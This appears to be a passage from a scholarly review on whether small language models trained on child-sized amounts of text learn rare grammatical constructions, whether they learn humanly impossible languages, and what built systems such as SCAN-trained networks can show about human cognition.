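BLiMP is of limited use for evaluating the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Some of the 2025 models scored about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so it does little to distinguish learners with modest experience from those with an enormous amount. Most of its sentences also test common grammar rather than the rare constructions the argument depends on.

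### Four cases with little evidence

Xiulin Yang and three colleagues built a benchmark for such constructions in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. The benchmark has 500 minimal pairs for each of nine sentence types, which belong to four groups.

- **Questions** test whether a model chooses the right auxiliary, as in "Will the man who did read the book leave?"
- **Islands** test whether it rejects gaps in forbidden places, as in "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
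- **Reflexives** test what "himself" and "herself" can refer to. "The boy said the girl likes herself" is grammatical, but "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not.
- **"Wanna"** tests when "want to" can contract. "Who do you want to kiss?" can become "Who do you wanna kiss?", but "Who do you want to laugh?" cannot become "Who do you wanna laugh?", because there "who" refers to the person laughing. Children judge such sentences as adults do by about three years and eleven months.

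The researchers trained networks on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. In the three smaller datasets, about three-quarters of the text was transcribed speech, including film subtitles. They also made versions of these three without direct evidence, which they defined as sentences that fit the correct rule but not its rival. They removed questions whose subject contains a relative clause, about 0.22% of all sentences, and sentences in which a reflexive follows at least two nouns or pronouns, about 0.07%. They had nothing to remove for islands or "wanna", where the missing evidence would be someone saying that a sentence is wrong.

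The researchers designed the filter to err toward removing too much. They checked 1,000 of the remaining candidate sentences for each rule and found six decisive reflexives and no decisive questions.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right. The transformers' scores are averages over three training runs. The last column gives the scores of a program that only counts sequences of up to five words.

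| | Transformer, no direct evidence, 10 million words | Transformer, no direct evidence, 50 million | Transformer, direct evidence kept, 50 million | Transformer, direct evidence kept, 100 million | Sequence counter, no direct evidence, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68% | 72% | 76% | 82% | 61% |
| Questions | 56% | 54% | 54% | 52% | 57% |
| Reflexives | 53% | 65% | 62% | 73% | 43% |
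| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 75% | 92% | 75% |

Each pair has two sentences, so a model that chose at random would get 50%. With 1,500 question pairs, a score of 54% can be statistically distinguishable from chance, but the model still gets 46% of them wrong.

Five times as much text did not raise the network's score on questions, and neither did restoring the direct evidence, which amounts to about 3,000 sentences at the 10-million-word size. This lack of improvement is more telling than the low starting score, because a steady rise might have meant that the network was just learning slowly and needed more of the same input. A GPT-2 model trained on 40 gigabytes of text reached 79%, so the design can do much better on questions, but only with far more text than a child gets.

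Scores varied widely within each group. Without direct evidence, the transformers trained on 50 million words were right on 91% of pairs like "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" They were right on only 42% of pairs like "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?", where the gap falls inside a relative clause, so they chose the ungrammatical sentence more often than the grammatical one. With reflexives, they scored 80% when the wrong noun was in a higher clause, as in the example with the boy and the girl, but 50% when it was inside the subject, as in "The boy said the girl's dad likes herself."

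The sequence counter, a useful check, did slightly better than the transformers on questions and also did well on "wanna". "Who do you wanna laugh" is exactly five words long, so a model can reject it as an unusual string without knowing why it is ungrammatical. Islands and reflexives provide better evidence of structural learning, because the transformers clearly beat the counter on both. The evidence on islands is still mixed, because the benchmark study cites a stricter test by Chi-Yun Chang and colleagues in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM text failed to learn two of the three kinds of island.

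### Children on the same constructions

Children improve quickly on these constructions between the ages of three and six, as earlier experiments collected in the benchmark study show.

| | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 38% (3 years 2 months to 4 years 7 months) | 80% (4 years 7 months to 5 years 11 months) |
| Reflexives | 57.5% (4 to 4½ years) | 89.4% (6 to 6½ years) |
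| Islands, relative clause | 55.3% (3 to 4 years) | 92.5% (4 to 5 years) |
| Islands, clause with "after" and similar words | 67% (3 years) | 78% (4 years) |

The networks trained on 10 million words did about as well as four-year-olds on reflexives. But they reached only 73% after 100 million words, while children get close to 90% by age six. Children's accuracy on questions doubles over a period in which the networks' scores stay near chance.

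These percentages measure different things. The children had to produce sentences or act out their meaning, while the networks only had to give one of two sentences a higher probability. A child who forms 38% of questions correctly is not performing below chance, because the task does not involve choosing between two answers. Children may also know a rule and still make mistakes because a long sentence strains their memory.

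It is equally uncertain which network to compare with which child. A five-year-old may have heard as few as 6 million words or as many as 60 million, so the same child could correspond to either end of the networks' learning curve. The contrast in questions holds either way, because the networks score low at every size. For the other constructions, the comparison is too imprecise to establish how much more efficient children are.

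### Three added biases

The benchmark's authors also tested whether any of three built-in biases would bring small transformers, trained on 10 million words, closer to children.

Researchers first trained one group of networks on artificial strings of brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later in the string. This exposes the networks to connections between distant symbols before any English.

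A second group of networks received guidance from a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence depend on which others. During training, the networks learned to attend to words that are close in the sentence's structure, even if they are far apart in the text. This is strong help, because the parser already contains a lot of information about English.

The remaining bias imitates a young child's limited memory. In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that such limits help children by making them concentrate on short stretches of speech. To simulate this, the researchers reduced a network's attention to each earlier word by

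distance × 0.6^t,

where t is the number of the pass through the training text. On the first pass, a word ten places back loses 6 points from its attention score before the network converts the scores into proportions. By the tenth pass it loses only 0.06, so the limit has almost disappeared.

Guidance from the parser produced the best overall results on BLiMP and two similar tests, and the memory limit came second. On the new benchmark the gains were smaller and less consistent. The parser helped with questions and reflexives but not with islands, where bracket practice combined with the memory limit did help. None of the changes consistently closed the gap with children.

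The researchers tried only one version of each bias, on one small network, so other versions might work better. But the results show that a bias can improve a model's grammar in general without helping much with the cases nativists rely on. They also don't support the idea that any general preference for structure would be enough.

BabyLM entrants have often tried presenting simple sentences before complicated ones, as parents may do. Ordering the text by hand has not consistently improved results. Letting the model's progress determine the order has had larger effects, though this method has no obvious counterpart in children.

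### Learning from related sentences

Removing a construction from the training text shows whether a network can learn it from other sentences. Abhinav Patil and colleagues (2024) did this for several constructions in BLiMP and found that language models could often generalise from indirect evidence. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald (2024) similarly found that models can partly learn phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from more common, related phrases.

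In the benchmark's own comparison, however, restoring the direct evidence had no consistent effect. The score on "wanna" was higher without that evidence, although the filter targeted other constructions. The researchers suggest that removing many questions made those containing "wanna" relatively more common. Scores also varied considerably between training runs.

Other rare patterns seem to need direct exposure. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, hid one word at a time from eight models entered in the 2024 challenge and measured the probability each gave to the missing word. In sentences such as "He has not been put on trial, let alone found guilty", the GPT-BERT model trained on 100 million words gave "let" and "alone" average probabilities of about 95% and 94%. For "much less", which can mean the same thing, the figures were 62% and 52%.

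That model's training text contained "much less" 765 times and "let alone" 439 times. But only about 100 of the uses of "much less" had the relevant meaning, and the rest were ordinary comparisons such as "John worked much less than Mary". A learner therefore has fewer useful examples of "much less" than of "let alone", and more misleading ones.

The same model also learned a more abstract pattern from phrases such as "day after day", in which the two nouns must match. When one noun was hidden in phrases with "upon" that never occurred in its training text, the model gave the correct noun an average probability of 81%. The version trained on 10 million words gave it only 18%, and most of the other models also did much worse. These results show that 100 million words can be enough to learn some rare patterns, but they come from the best of the eight models, under rules that did not yet limit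 repeated training. The tests also provide little evidence about whether the model understood the phrases.

### Small words as signposts

Function words, such as "the", "of" and "is", may help a learner find the structure of ordinary sentences. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, found that in all 186 languages they examined, function words are few but very frequent, occur with particular kinds of phrase, and tend to stand at the edges of phrases. "The", for example, signals that a noun phrase is beginning.

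To test whether these properties help, the researchers altered English Wikipedia text and trained a new set of transformers on each version. They altered the BLiMP sentences in the same way and left out pairs that the changes would have made meaningless.

| Training text | Score on the remaining BLiMP pairs |
|---|---|
| Natural English | 72.7% |
| Only five function words | 70.9% |
| About 1,200 function words instead of 116 | 69.7% |
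| Function words moved away from phrase edges | 69.7% |
| Each function word determined by the next word | 67.4% |
| Function words shuffled at random | 67.0% |
| No function words | 60.7% |

Natural English gave the best result, although its lead over the version with five function words was not statistically significant. Breaking the link between function words and types of phrase did more harm than changing their number or position. Yang and colleagues suggest that languages may have evolved in this direction because learners are more successful at passing on what they can learn easily. If so, some of what looks like a bias in the child may be a feature of the language. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it used written English and compared versions of it without testing whether any of them was enough for a model to learn human-like grammar.

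### Speech to children and nothing else

Most of these models were trained on a mixture of text that included books or subtitles. Networks trained only on transcripts of conversations with children have usually done poorly on the difficult constructions, including questions in Yedetore and colleagues' experiment and parasitic gaps in Lan, Chemla and Katzir's.

The source of the text seems to matter less for common grammar. Francesca Padovani and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 networks on 4.3 million words of either these transcripts or Wikipedia, and both kinds scored the same on BLiMP. On the new benchmark, transformers trained on Wikipedia did somewhat better with questions at every size, while those trained on the child-oriented mixture did much better with "wanna", which rarely appears in Wikipedia.

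Equal scores on BLiMP do not firmly establish that networks and children learn in different ways. Bazin and colleagues infer this because more realistic input should make a good model of a child perform better. But children may not depend on speech addressed to them, since they also learn to speak in communities where adults rarely address them. The test could also be too coarse to detect differences in what models learn from each source.

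### Two readings of the results

The benchmark paper concludes that inborn grammar is not the only possible route to generalisation. Its transformers had no built-in grammar and no direct evidence, yet after 10 million words they scored above chance in all four groups. Organisers of the first BabyLM challenge, including Wilcox (2025), similarly concluded that models can learn robust generalisations from a human amount of text, though not yet by mechanisms plausible for people.

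Bazin and colleagues emphasise that no model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently reaches human scores, and that performance is worst on the constructions that matter most to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Another test measured whether networks rely more on structural or superficial patterns, and most entries in the first challenge relied more on superficial ones. Bazin and colleagues conclude that such models have neither refuted the argument nor shown that inborn grammar is necessary.

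Both conclusions can be true, since the first is about what is possible and the second is about how well current networks do it. But scoring above chance is a weak form of generalisation. For questions, the best-known example in the debate, these networks provide almost no support for empiricism. The results for reflexives and some islands support it better, because scores rise with experience and exceed what short sequences of words can explain.

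### What a transcript leaves out

The gap may also arise because children receive more than words. The stress and rhythm of speech can mark phrase boundaries and make function words sound different from nouns and verbs. Adults point, share a child's attention and respond to what the child says. A child who knows what a speaker means has another clue to how the sentence fits together. The benchmark study cites work by Aditya Yedetore and Najoung Kim (2024), who found that training transformers on meaning as well as form made them more likely to follow structural rules.

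Attempts to add some of this experience to BabyLM models have had little success so far. No entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' own models in 2024 or 2025. Some entrants instead used a larger model as a teacher. In the best of these entries, the small model continued a story and the teacher scored the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity. Choshen and colleagues report that none of the models trained through interaction outperformed those in the text-only track. These are weak tests of what children gain from seeing and talking, because captioned still pictures are a poor substitute for watching people act, and a creativity score is not much like a parent's reply.

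Blind children provide better evidence about the role of vision. In *Language and Experience*, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described how these children acquire language without seeing what people are talking about, so sight cannot be necessary for learning grammar. The benchmark paper cites this evidence in defence of training on text alone. But a blind child still hears intonation, handles objects, takes part in conversations and usually has some idea of what the other person wants.

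## Can language models learn languages that people cannot?

The BabyLM experiments compare networks with children on things that children learn, but Chomsky and his supporters think it is more revealing to look at what people can't learn. In a 2023 newspaper essay, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs such as ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If so, a network's success with English is weak evidence of how people learn English, because the network would have succeeded with almost anything. Pinker and Prince had similarly objected that the 1986 network could learn to reverse every word.

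Researchers can test the objection by comparing how quickly a network learns different invented languages. Differences in speed show the network's inductive bias, and researchers can then ask whether people share it.

### What makes a language impossible

In this debate, an impossible language is one that a child could not acquire as a native language. The usual example is a language with a rule that counts words, such as one that makes a sentence negative by putting "not" after the third word. "The dog will bark" would become "The dog will not bark", as in English. But "The dog in the corner will bark" would become "The dog in not the corner will bark", with "not" splitting the phrase "in the corner".

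Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) write in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* that no human language has a rule that requires counting past the second position. They distinguish languages with such a rule, which are impossible, from implausible languages, which only combine features that rarely occur together. For example, a language with prepositions would be implausible if it put the possessor before the thing possessed, because languages with prepositions nearly always put the possessor after it, as in "the house of the man".

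A pattern may also be missing from the world's languages because of migration or other historical accidents, and it would be unethical to raise a child on an invented language to test whether children could learn the pattern. The direct evidence therefore comes from a few experiments with people who already had a native language.

One of the earliest experiments on whether people can learn unnatural languages, recounted in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024), involved Christopher, a savant with a gift for languages. Researchers taught him Berber and an invented language called Epun, which had some unnatural rules. *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2020) summarises the results. Neither Christopher nor a comparison group of ordinary adults mastered a rule that marked emphasis on the third word of a sentence. The comparison group eventually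 learned some other unnatural rules that Christopher could not, such as reversing subject and verb to make a sentence negative. The researchers concluded that Christopher had only his language faculty to rely on, while the others could also use general reasoning.

In the brain-imaging study *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct*, Musso, Moro and colleagues (2003) taught German speakers real rules of Italian or Japanese and invented rules that used the same words. One invented rule put the negative marker after the third word, and another formed questions by reversing the whole sentence. As participants learned, activity in Broca's area, a brain region important for speech, increased only for the real rules. But they mastered the invented rules too, although they responded more slowly. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) point out in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that participants learned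 the invented Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real language.

A nativist can reply that the participants worked out the invented rules as puzzles, without using their faculty for language, and the imaging results are consistent with this. But if adults can learn an impossible rule by other means, a network's success in learning one does not show that it differs from people.

### English altered three ways

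Chomsky and his co-authors based their claim on Mitchell and Bowers's experiment with an LSTM. The network learned to predict words in about 90 million words of Wikipedia text. In the altered versions of the text, a marker appeared at a random point in each sentence, and everything after it followed an unnatural rule. Mitchell and Bowers tested whether the network gave a higher probability to the verb form that agreed with the subject in number.

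| Version of English | What follows the marker | Correct verb form |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (no marker) | 79.3% |
| Reversed | The remaining words in reverse order | 79.3% |
| Repeated | One word 23 times, then the rest of the sentence | 73.2% |
| Shuffled vocabulary | A fixed substitute for every remaining word | 75.6% |

In the repeated version, the test sentences had the form "The dog [marker] bark bark bark ... barks". The network had to predict "barks" at the correct position despite 23 copies of the wrong form before it. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant, and Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the network had no bias towards the kinds of grammar found in human languages.

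However, the test covered only one point of grammar. It was run only at the end of training, so it could not show whether the network had learned the altered versions more slowly. The standard error for the repeated version was 4.6 percentage points, so the experiment could also easily have missed a real handicap of several points.

### How hard each version is to learn

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested more alterations of English and followed the networks throughout training. They trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on BabyLM text, five times for each version. The examples below treat each word as a unit, although GPT-2 splits some words into pieces.

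| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| None | He cleans his very messy bookshelf |
| Random shuffle, different for every sentence | cleans his messy He bookshelf very |
| Shuffle by length, the same for all sentences of equal length | very He bookshelf cleans messy his |
| Local shuffle, the same within every group of three words | his He cleans bookshelf very messy |
| Every other word first, then the rest | He his messy cleans very bookshelf |
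| Partial reversal, after a marker R | He cleans his R bookshelf messy very |
| Full reversal | bookshelf messy very R his cleans He |
| Counting, with a singular marker S four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |

The control for the counting version put the marker right after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf". The control for the reversed versions included the marker R but no reversal.

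The main measure was perplexity, which is based on the surprisal of each word:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits).

If a network gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if the network had given each word a probability of 1/4. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

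All the alterations except the random shuffle follow a reversible rule. A learner that had fully learned the rule would give an altered sentence the same probability as the original, so its perplexity would be the same for both. Higher perplexity on the altered sentences therefore shows that the network has not fully learned to use the rule. This reasoning doesn't apply to the random shuffle, which destroys information that no learner could recover.

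Throughout training, ordinary English had lower perplexity than any of the shuffled versions. The random shuffle was hardest, followed by the shuffles by length and then the local shuffles, which were easier when the groups were smaller. The reversed versions came much closer to their control, and the counting version differed very little from its control.

The counting rule barely affected overall perplexity, so Kallini and colleagues measured the surprisal of the marker itself. The networks predicted the marker best when it came straight after the verb, and omitting it there also raised surprisal the most. They learned to predict it four words or tokens later, though less well, and did better when the distance was counted in tokens than in whole words.

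The researchers also copied internal activity from a sentence with a plural subject into the same sentence with a singular one, to find where the network stored the subject's grammatical number. In both the counting versions and the control, this information moved from the subject's position to the last position before the marker. The control network reached nearly perfect results on this test after about 1,500 training steps, earlier than the others. The counting rule therefore slowed learning, but the networks trained on it learned much the same solution.

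### Counting words or finding phrases

In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024), the linguist Tim Hunter argues that the comparison between the counting version and its control does not test what linguists claim. The control puts the marker next to the verb, and the counting version puts it some distance away. Linguists accept that related words can be apart, but claim that phrases, never counting, determine their positions. Both versions also keep all the ordinary English rules that depend on phrases, including agreement with the subject, so the counting version might be harder only because it adds another rule.

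Hunter proposed comparing the counting rule with a rule that puts the marker after the verb's object, wherever the object ends.

| Marker four words after the verb | Marker after the object |
|---|---|
| He clean his very messy bookshelf S | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |
| He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He clean it with a big S red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom |

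This comparison is difficult in practice because someone has to decide where each object ends, which is sometimes controversial and hard to automate. Hunter therefore suggested another design, which keeps the control but counts four words from the place where an auxiliary such as "will" would stand. Its weakness is that the marker in the control always follows a verb, which makes it easier to predict for reasons unrelated to phrases.

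Hunter argues only that this experiment did not test whether language models share the human preference for phrases over counting. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) agree that his analysis leaves the question open, though the title of their paper, *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, gives a negative answer for the probabilities they measured.

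### Twelve languages, then nine

Kallini and colleagues had altered only English. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 networks on 12 languages from four families, using translations of the same sentences so the content would match. They applied shuffles and full reversal to each language.

In 11 of the 12 languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than all its altered versions at every point checked. Italian was the exception, because swapping neighbouring words gave a slightly lower perplexity, though the difference was not statistically significant. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the real language's advantage over some alterations faded late in training.

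But no perplexity cutoff separated real languages from impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three. A program that sorted the two classes by perplexity had an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 means no errors.

*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) reports a more negative result. The researchers trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier on average in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. It was easier for eight of the nine languages when the alteration swapped neighbouring words, but for only two when the alteration reversed the whole sentence or exchanged its first and third words. Perplexity also varied more between languages than between versions of the same language. Altered Danish, for example, was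 closer in perplexity to real Danish than to altered Russian.

A count of wins does not measure their size. Many of the learning curves nearly coincided, so some wins and losses were tiny. Swapping two words also leaves most of a long sentence intact, so a large effect would be surprising.

The results for full reversal are harder to explain, because it was usually harmful in the 12-language study and usually harmless in the nine-language one. The difference may come partly from how the networks divided text into units. Ziv and colleagues used whole words, while Kallini and colleagues used word pieces, so reversing a sentence also reversed the pieces within words such as "bookshelf". Yang and colleagues' networks also used word pieces for most languages. Ziv and colleagues also list differences in the amount of text and the training settings, but argue that a real preference for human languages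 should persist despite them.

The comparison between languages is weaker evidence against the networks than it appears. Perplexity depends both on how learnable a language's grammar is and on how the language divides into units, so Russian may have higher perplexity than shuffled English without being less natural. Comparing versions of the same language avoids much of this problem, but the two studies disagree on those comparisons.

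Tests of implausible languages also gave mixed results. Yang and colleagues rearranged only the words inside noun phrases, producing orders such as "books three the interesting", which no known language uses as its normal order. Networks predicted these orders no worse than common ones. Any fixed order gave lower perplexity than the original text, probably because real languages allow exceptions such as "a beautiful five days". But when each network had to choose between the order it was trained on and another, networks trained on the two unattested orders did worse than those trained on real languages. Xu and colleagues found that networks learned implausible languages more slowly but eventually did about as well on some measures.

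### Bigger models and a head start

All these studies used small networks. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 with much larger models that they trained further on altered English. The table shows how much each alteration raised perplexity above the matching control's.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
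|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Shuffle by length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Every other word first | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Counting words | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages as long as the alteration preserves meaning. They attribute this to size, but the larger models had also read trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they saw any altered sentences. The smallest Qwen model had much smaller gaps than GPT-2, and a Qwen model 28 times larger had only modestly smaller gaps than that. Prior knowledge of English may therefore explain much of the improvement.

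These models are more like the German adults in the brain-imaging study than like a child learning a first language. Like those adults, they have already learned at least one real language and can pick up an altered one by learning how it differs. Their success doesn't show which languages a network could easily learn from scratch.

### Keeping related words close

Kallini and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 more easily learns languages with information locality, in which words that help to predict each other tend to be close together. Shuffling a whole sentence scatters such words, while shuffling words only within groups of three keeps them fairly near each other. This fits their finding that whole-sentence shuffles were harder for GPT-2 to learn.

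In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a measure called m-local entropy. It is the uncertainty about the next symbol when a reader knows only the previous m − 1 symbols. With m = 3, for example, a reader of "The keys to the cabinet are" would have to predict "are" from "the cabinet" alone, which gives no hint of a plural. Languages with higher m-local entropy were harder for both transformers and LSTMs to learn. This held for altered natural text and for artificial languages generated by simple probabilistic machines.

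People have a similar preference. Sentences become harder to understand as related words move apart, probably because listeners must hold the earlier word in memory. Many languages favour word orders that keep these distances short. *Language Re-generation* (Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the brain can still combine words in scrambled sentences if related words stay near each other.

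Mohammadi and colleagues also trained some of Kallini's networks to turn altered sentences back into ordinary English. Related words tended to be closer together in the output than in the original sentences, which fits a bias towards locality. But even in the easiest condition, the networks restored only about 29% of short sentences exactly, so some of the shorter distances may come from mistakes that made the sentences simpler.

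Locality does not explain everything that linguists consider impossible. Reversing a whole sentence leaves every pair of words the same distance apart, so a learner sensitive only to distance should find the reversed language nearly as easy. Jia and colleagues found roughly this for GPT-2, whose perplexity rose by only 1.1%. Locality also predicts that a marker four words from its verb will be harder to learn than one beside it, whether or not the rule counts words, so the human preference for rules based on phrases over rules that count words would have to come from something else.

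### Falsified, or in need of refinement

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that the experiments have already settled the matter. They say the hardest languages in these studies were hard for uninteresting reasons. A random shuffle has no order to learn, and a shuffle by length amounts to a different random language for every sentence length. Any learning method must do badly on some data, so such failures are unsurprising. The models' successes are more informative, in their view, because the models learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English, which a good model of human learning should not do. They add that the models need far more text than children do.

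They are right that a model learning shuffled sentences slowly at first is weak evidence of a human-like bias. But they write that Kallini and colleagues reported only two languages harder to learn than English. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on that study, reply that all the altered versions of English were harder, though some only slightly.

Justifying the word "falsify" would also require better evidence about people than anyone has. A network that learns a counting rule differs from people only if people in the same position would fail to learn it or learn it more slowly. Adults in the brain-imaging study learned such a rule. Bowers and Mitchell's conclusion is stronger against the claim that today's networks learn language *in the same way* as children than against the claim that the networks share some human biases.

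In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) treat both kinds of result as useful. They propose a cycle of research:

1. Collect clear examples of possible and impossible languages.
2. Train networks on matched pairs of them.
3. Identify the networks' biases and state exactly how each might correspond to a human one.
4. Change the networks, their training text or their objective so that they separate the two classes better, then test them again.

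One of their ideas is to limit a transformer's nearly perfect memory for earlier words, which might strengthen its preference for patterns that link nearby words. The benchmark study of models trained on child-sized amounts of language tried a similar limit, with mixed results.

Researchers could adjust a network until it separates languages people can learn from those they cannot, just as they already expect. If it does this only for the languages used to design it, they have built in the distinction without explaining it. The adjusted network would also have to predict how hard new languages are to learn, preferably ones that people then try to learn.

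### A test of counting against phrases

Hunter's comparison between counting and phrases is the most promising way to decide between these positions, and Kallini and Potts list his language pairs among the topics to pursue. Researchers could combine it with McCoy, Frank and Linzen's method of training networks on ambiguous examples.

In "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", the marker S comes four words after the verb and also at the end of the object, so its position fits two possible rules. Researchers could train networks from scratch on about as much text as a child encounters, with every marked sentence fitting both rules. They could then test whether a network assigns a higher probability to "He clean the bookshelf S with glee" or "He clean the bookshelf with glee S". Because both rules fit the same training sentences, a preference for one could not result from that rule making the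 text more predictable. The training text would also need unmarked sentences with longer and shorter objects, so that the network could learn what an object is.

If networks of several designs consistently chose the phrase rule, Bowers and Mitchell could no longer say that networks lack this human bias. Locality could not explain the choice, because the marker is equally close to the verb in all the training examples. If the networks chose the counting rule or varied from run to run, the case against them would be much stronger than it is now. Kallini and Potts could then try to change the design, but a redesigned network would also have to succeed on other pairs of rules.

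People would need to take the same test. If adults who learned from the ambiguous sentences also chose the counting rule, they would not differ from a network that did. If they chose the phrase rule, they might be applying knowledge of their native language, so the most useful participants would be young children learning a few marked sentences in a game.

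## What a working system can and cannot show

If networks trained on the ambiguous sentences followed the phrase rule, researchers could conclude that a network can use phrases rather than counting without anyone building in that preference, but not yet that people's preference for phrases has the same source. The cases so far involve five kinds of conclusion, and each needs different evidence.

### Five uses of a built system

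The most modest use of a system is to show that something is possible. To show this, the system must do the task itself, and its builders must not have supplied the disputed part of the solution. The Logic Theorist met this standard for finding simple proofs. Newell and Simon's planning program did not meet it for insight if, as Dreyfus argued, they supplied the insight themselves by sorting the operators.

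A working system can also refute the claim that a task *requires* some ingredient, if the system lacks that ingredient and succeeds under the conditions the claim covers. Deep Blue refuted the claim that master-level chess requires humanlike thought, because that claim set no limit on how much a player could calculate.

*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) gives a more general example. Learning theorists long assumed that a good learner must consider only a limited range of hypotheses, since a learner flexible enough to memorise its examples would fail on new ones. As networks grow, their errors on new examples first fall and then rise, as this view predicts, but they fall again in still larger networks. Good generalisation therefore doesn't require a hard limit on hypotheses. The large networks still have an inductive bias,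 a soft preference for simple hypotheses, so the result counts against the form of nativism that posits a hard limit, but not against others.

Building a system can expose gaps in a vague theory. When Gobet turned a verbal account of chess memory into a program, the program could produce almost any level of recall, so the account did not predict a particular level. Such a result counts against a theory only if the program represents it fairly. Even then, the result shows a fault in the theory but provides no direct evidence about people.

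A system can also generate predictions about people, as CHREST did when its larger net recalled slightly more of random chess positions. The prediction should follow from the theory's main assumptions rather than from a convenient setting of the model, and someone has to test it. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* describes networks that learned to infer that A ranks above C when A ranks above B and B ranks above C. The networks solved the problem in different ways, which led to different predictions. In a large experiment, people's behaviour conflicted with the predictions of one class of networks, whose solution had seemed intuitive.

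Identifying the mechanism that people use is the most demanding of the five. The system has to match people in ways that rival mechanisms would not, preferably in the steps towards an answer as well as the answer. Van Opheusden and colleagues partly did this when they checked their game-playing program against people's response times and eye movements.

### John loves Mary

A long dispute about how people combine ideas shows how easily these uses get confused. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", a property of thought they called systematicity. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know only one of the two sentences, but an ordinary speaker who knows one also knows the other.

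Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by supposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. The mind has symbols for John, Mary and loving, and a way of combining them that marks one person as the lover and the other as the loved. A mind with these symbols and this way of combining them can think both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network does not inherently have such parts. Its designer could give it a unit for "John loves Mary" but none for "Mary loves John", or train it on only one of these thoughts. Some networks might handle both thoughts, but connectionism would not explain why *every* person can. A designer could also make a network combine symbols, but they thought the symbols would then explain the ability and the network would merely implement them. Pinker and Prince said much the same of a network wired to follow the past-tense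 rule.

This argument is about explanation, and it is consistent with a network being systematic. Most later experiments tested the simpler question of whether networks could be systematic at all.

### Learning to jump twice

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) invented SCAN, a small command language with 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times. They trained 180 versions of a recurrent encoder-decoder network, five times each, and withheld different commands from training in each experiment.

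| Commands withheld from training | Best network's accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All that need 24 or more actions | 20.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

In both of the last two rows, the network learned a command by itself and saw how "twice", "and" and other words worked with other commands. The tests differ because turning left is also part of "walk left" and many other commands, so the network still practised using that action in longer sequences, but it had seen the jumping action only as the answer to "jump".

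The network's internal activity fits this explanation. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same pattern, its activity for "run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk". For "jump", the closest match among the training commands scored only 0.15. Little connected the new verb to the old ones, so what the network had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump".

When Lake and Baroni added eight longer commands with "jump" to the training, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks could generalise, but gradually, whereas someone who had grasped the rule for "twice" could apply it to any verb at once. Even a network that had learned "turn left" well failed on "jump right and turn left", though it correctly carried out the longer command "jump right and turn left twice".

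Other researchers soon questioned how much the failure meant. *Jump to better conclusions (2019)* argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, so even success on it might prove little. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics (2019)* described a recurrent network that did substantially better at applying "jump". *Compositionality decomposed (2019)* reported that convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, also did better than recurrent ones, although the convolutional networks' errors suggested they had not fully mastered any of the rules. The original failure therefore came partly from the designs Lake and Baroni tested.

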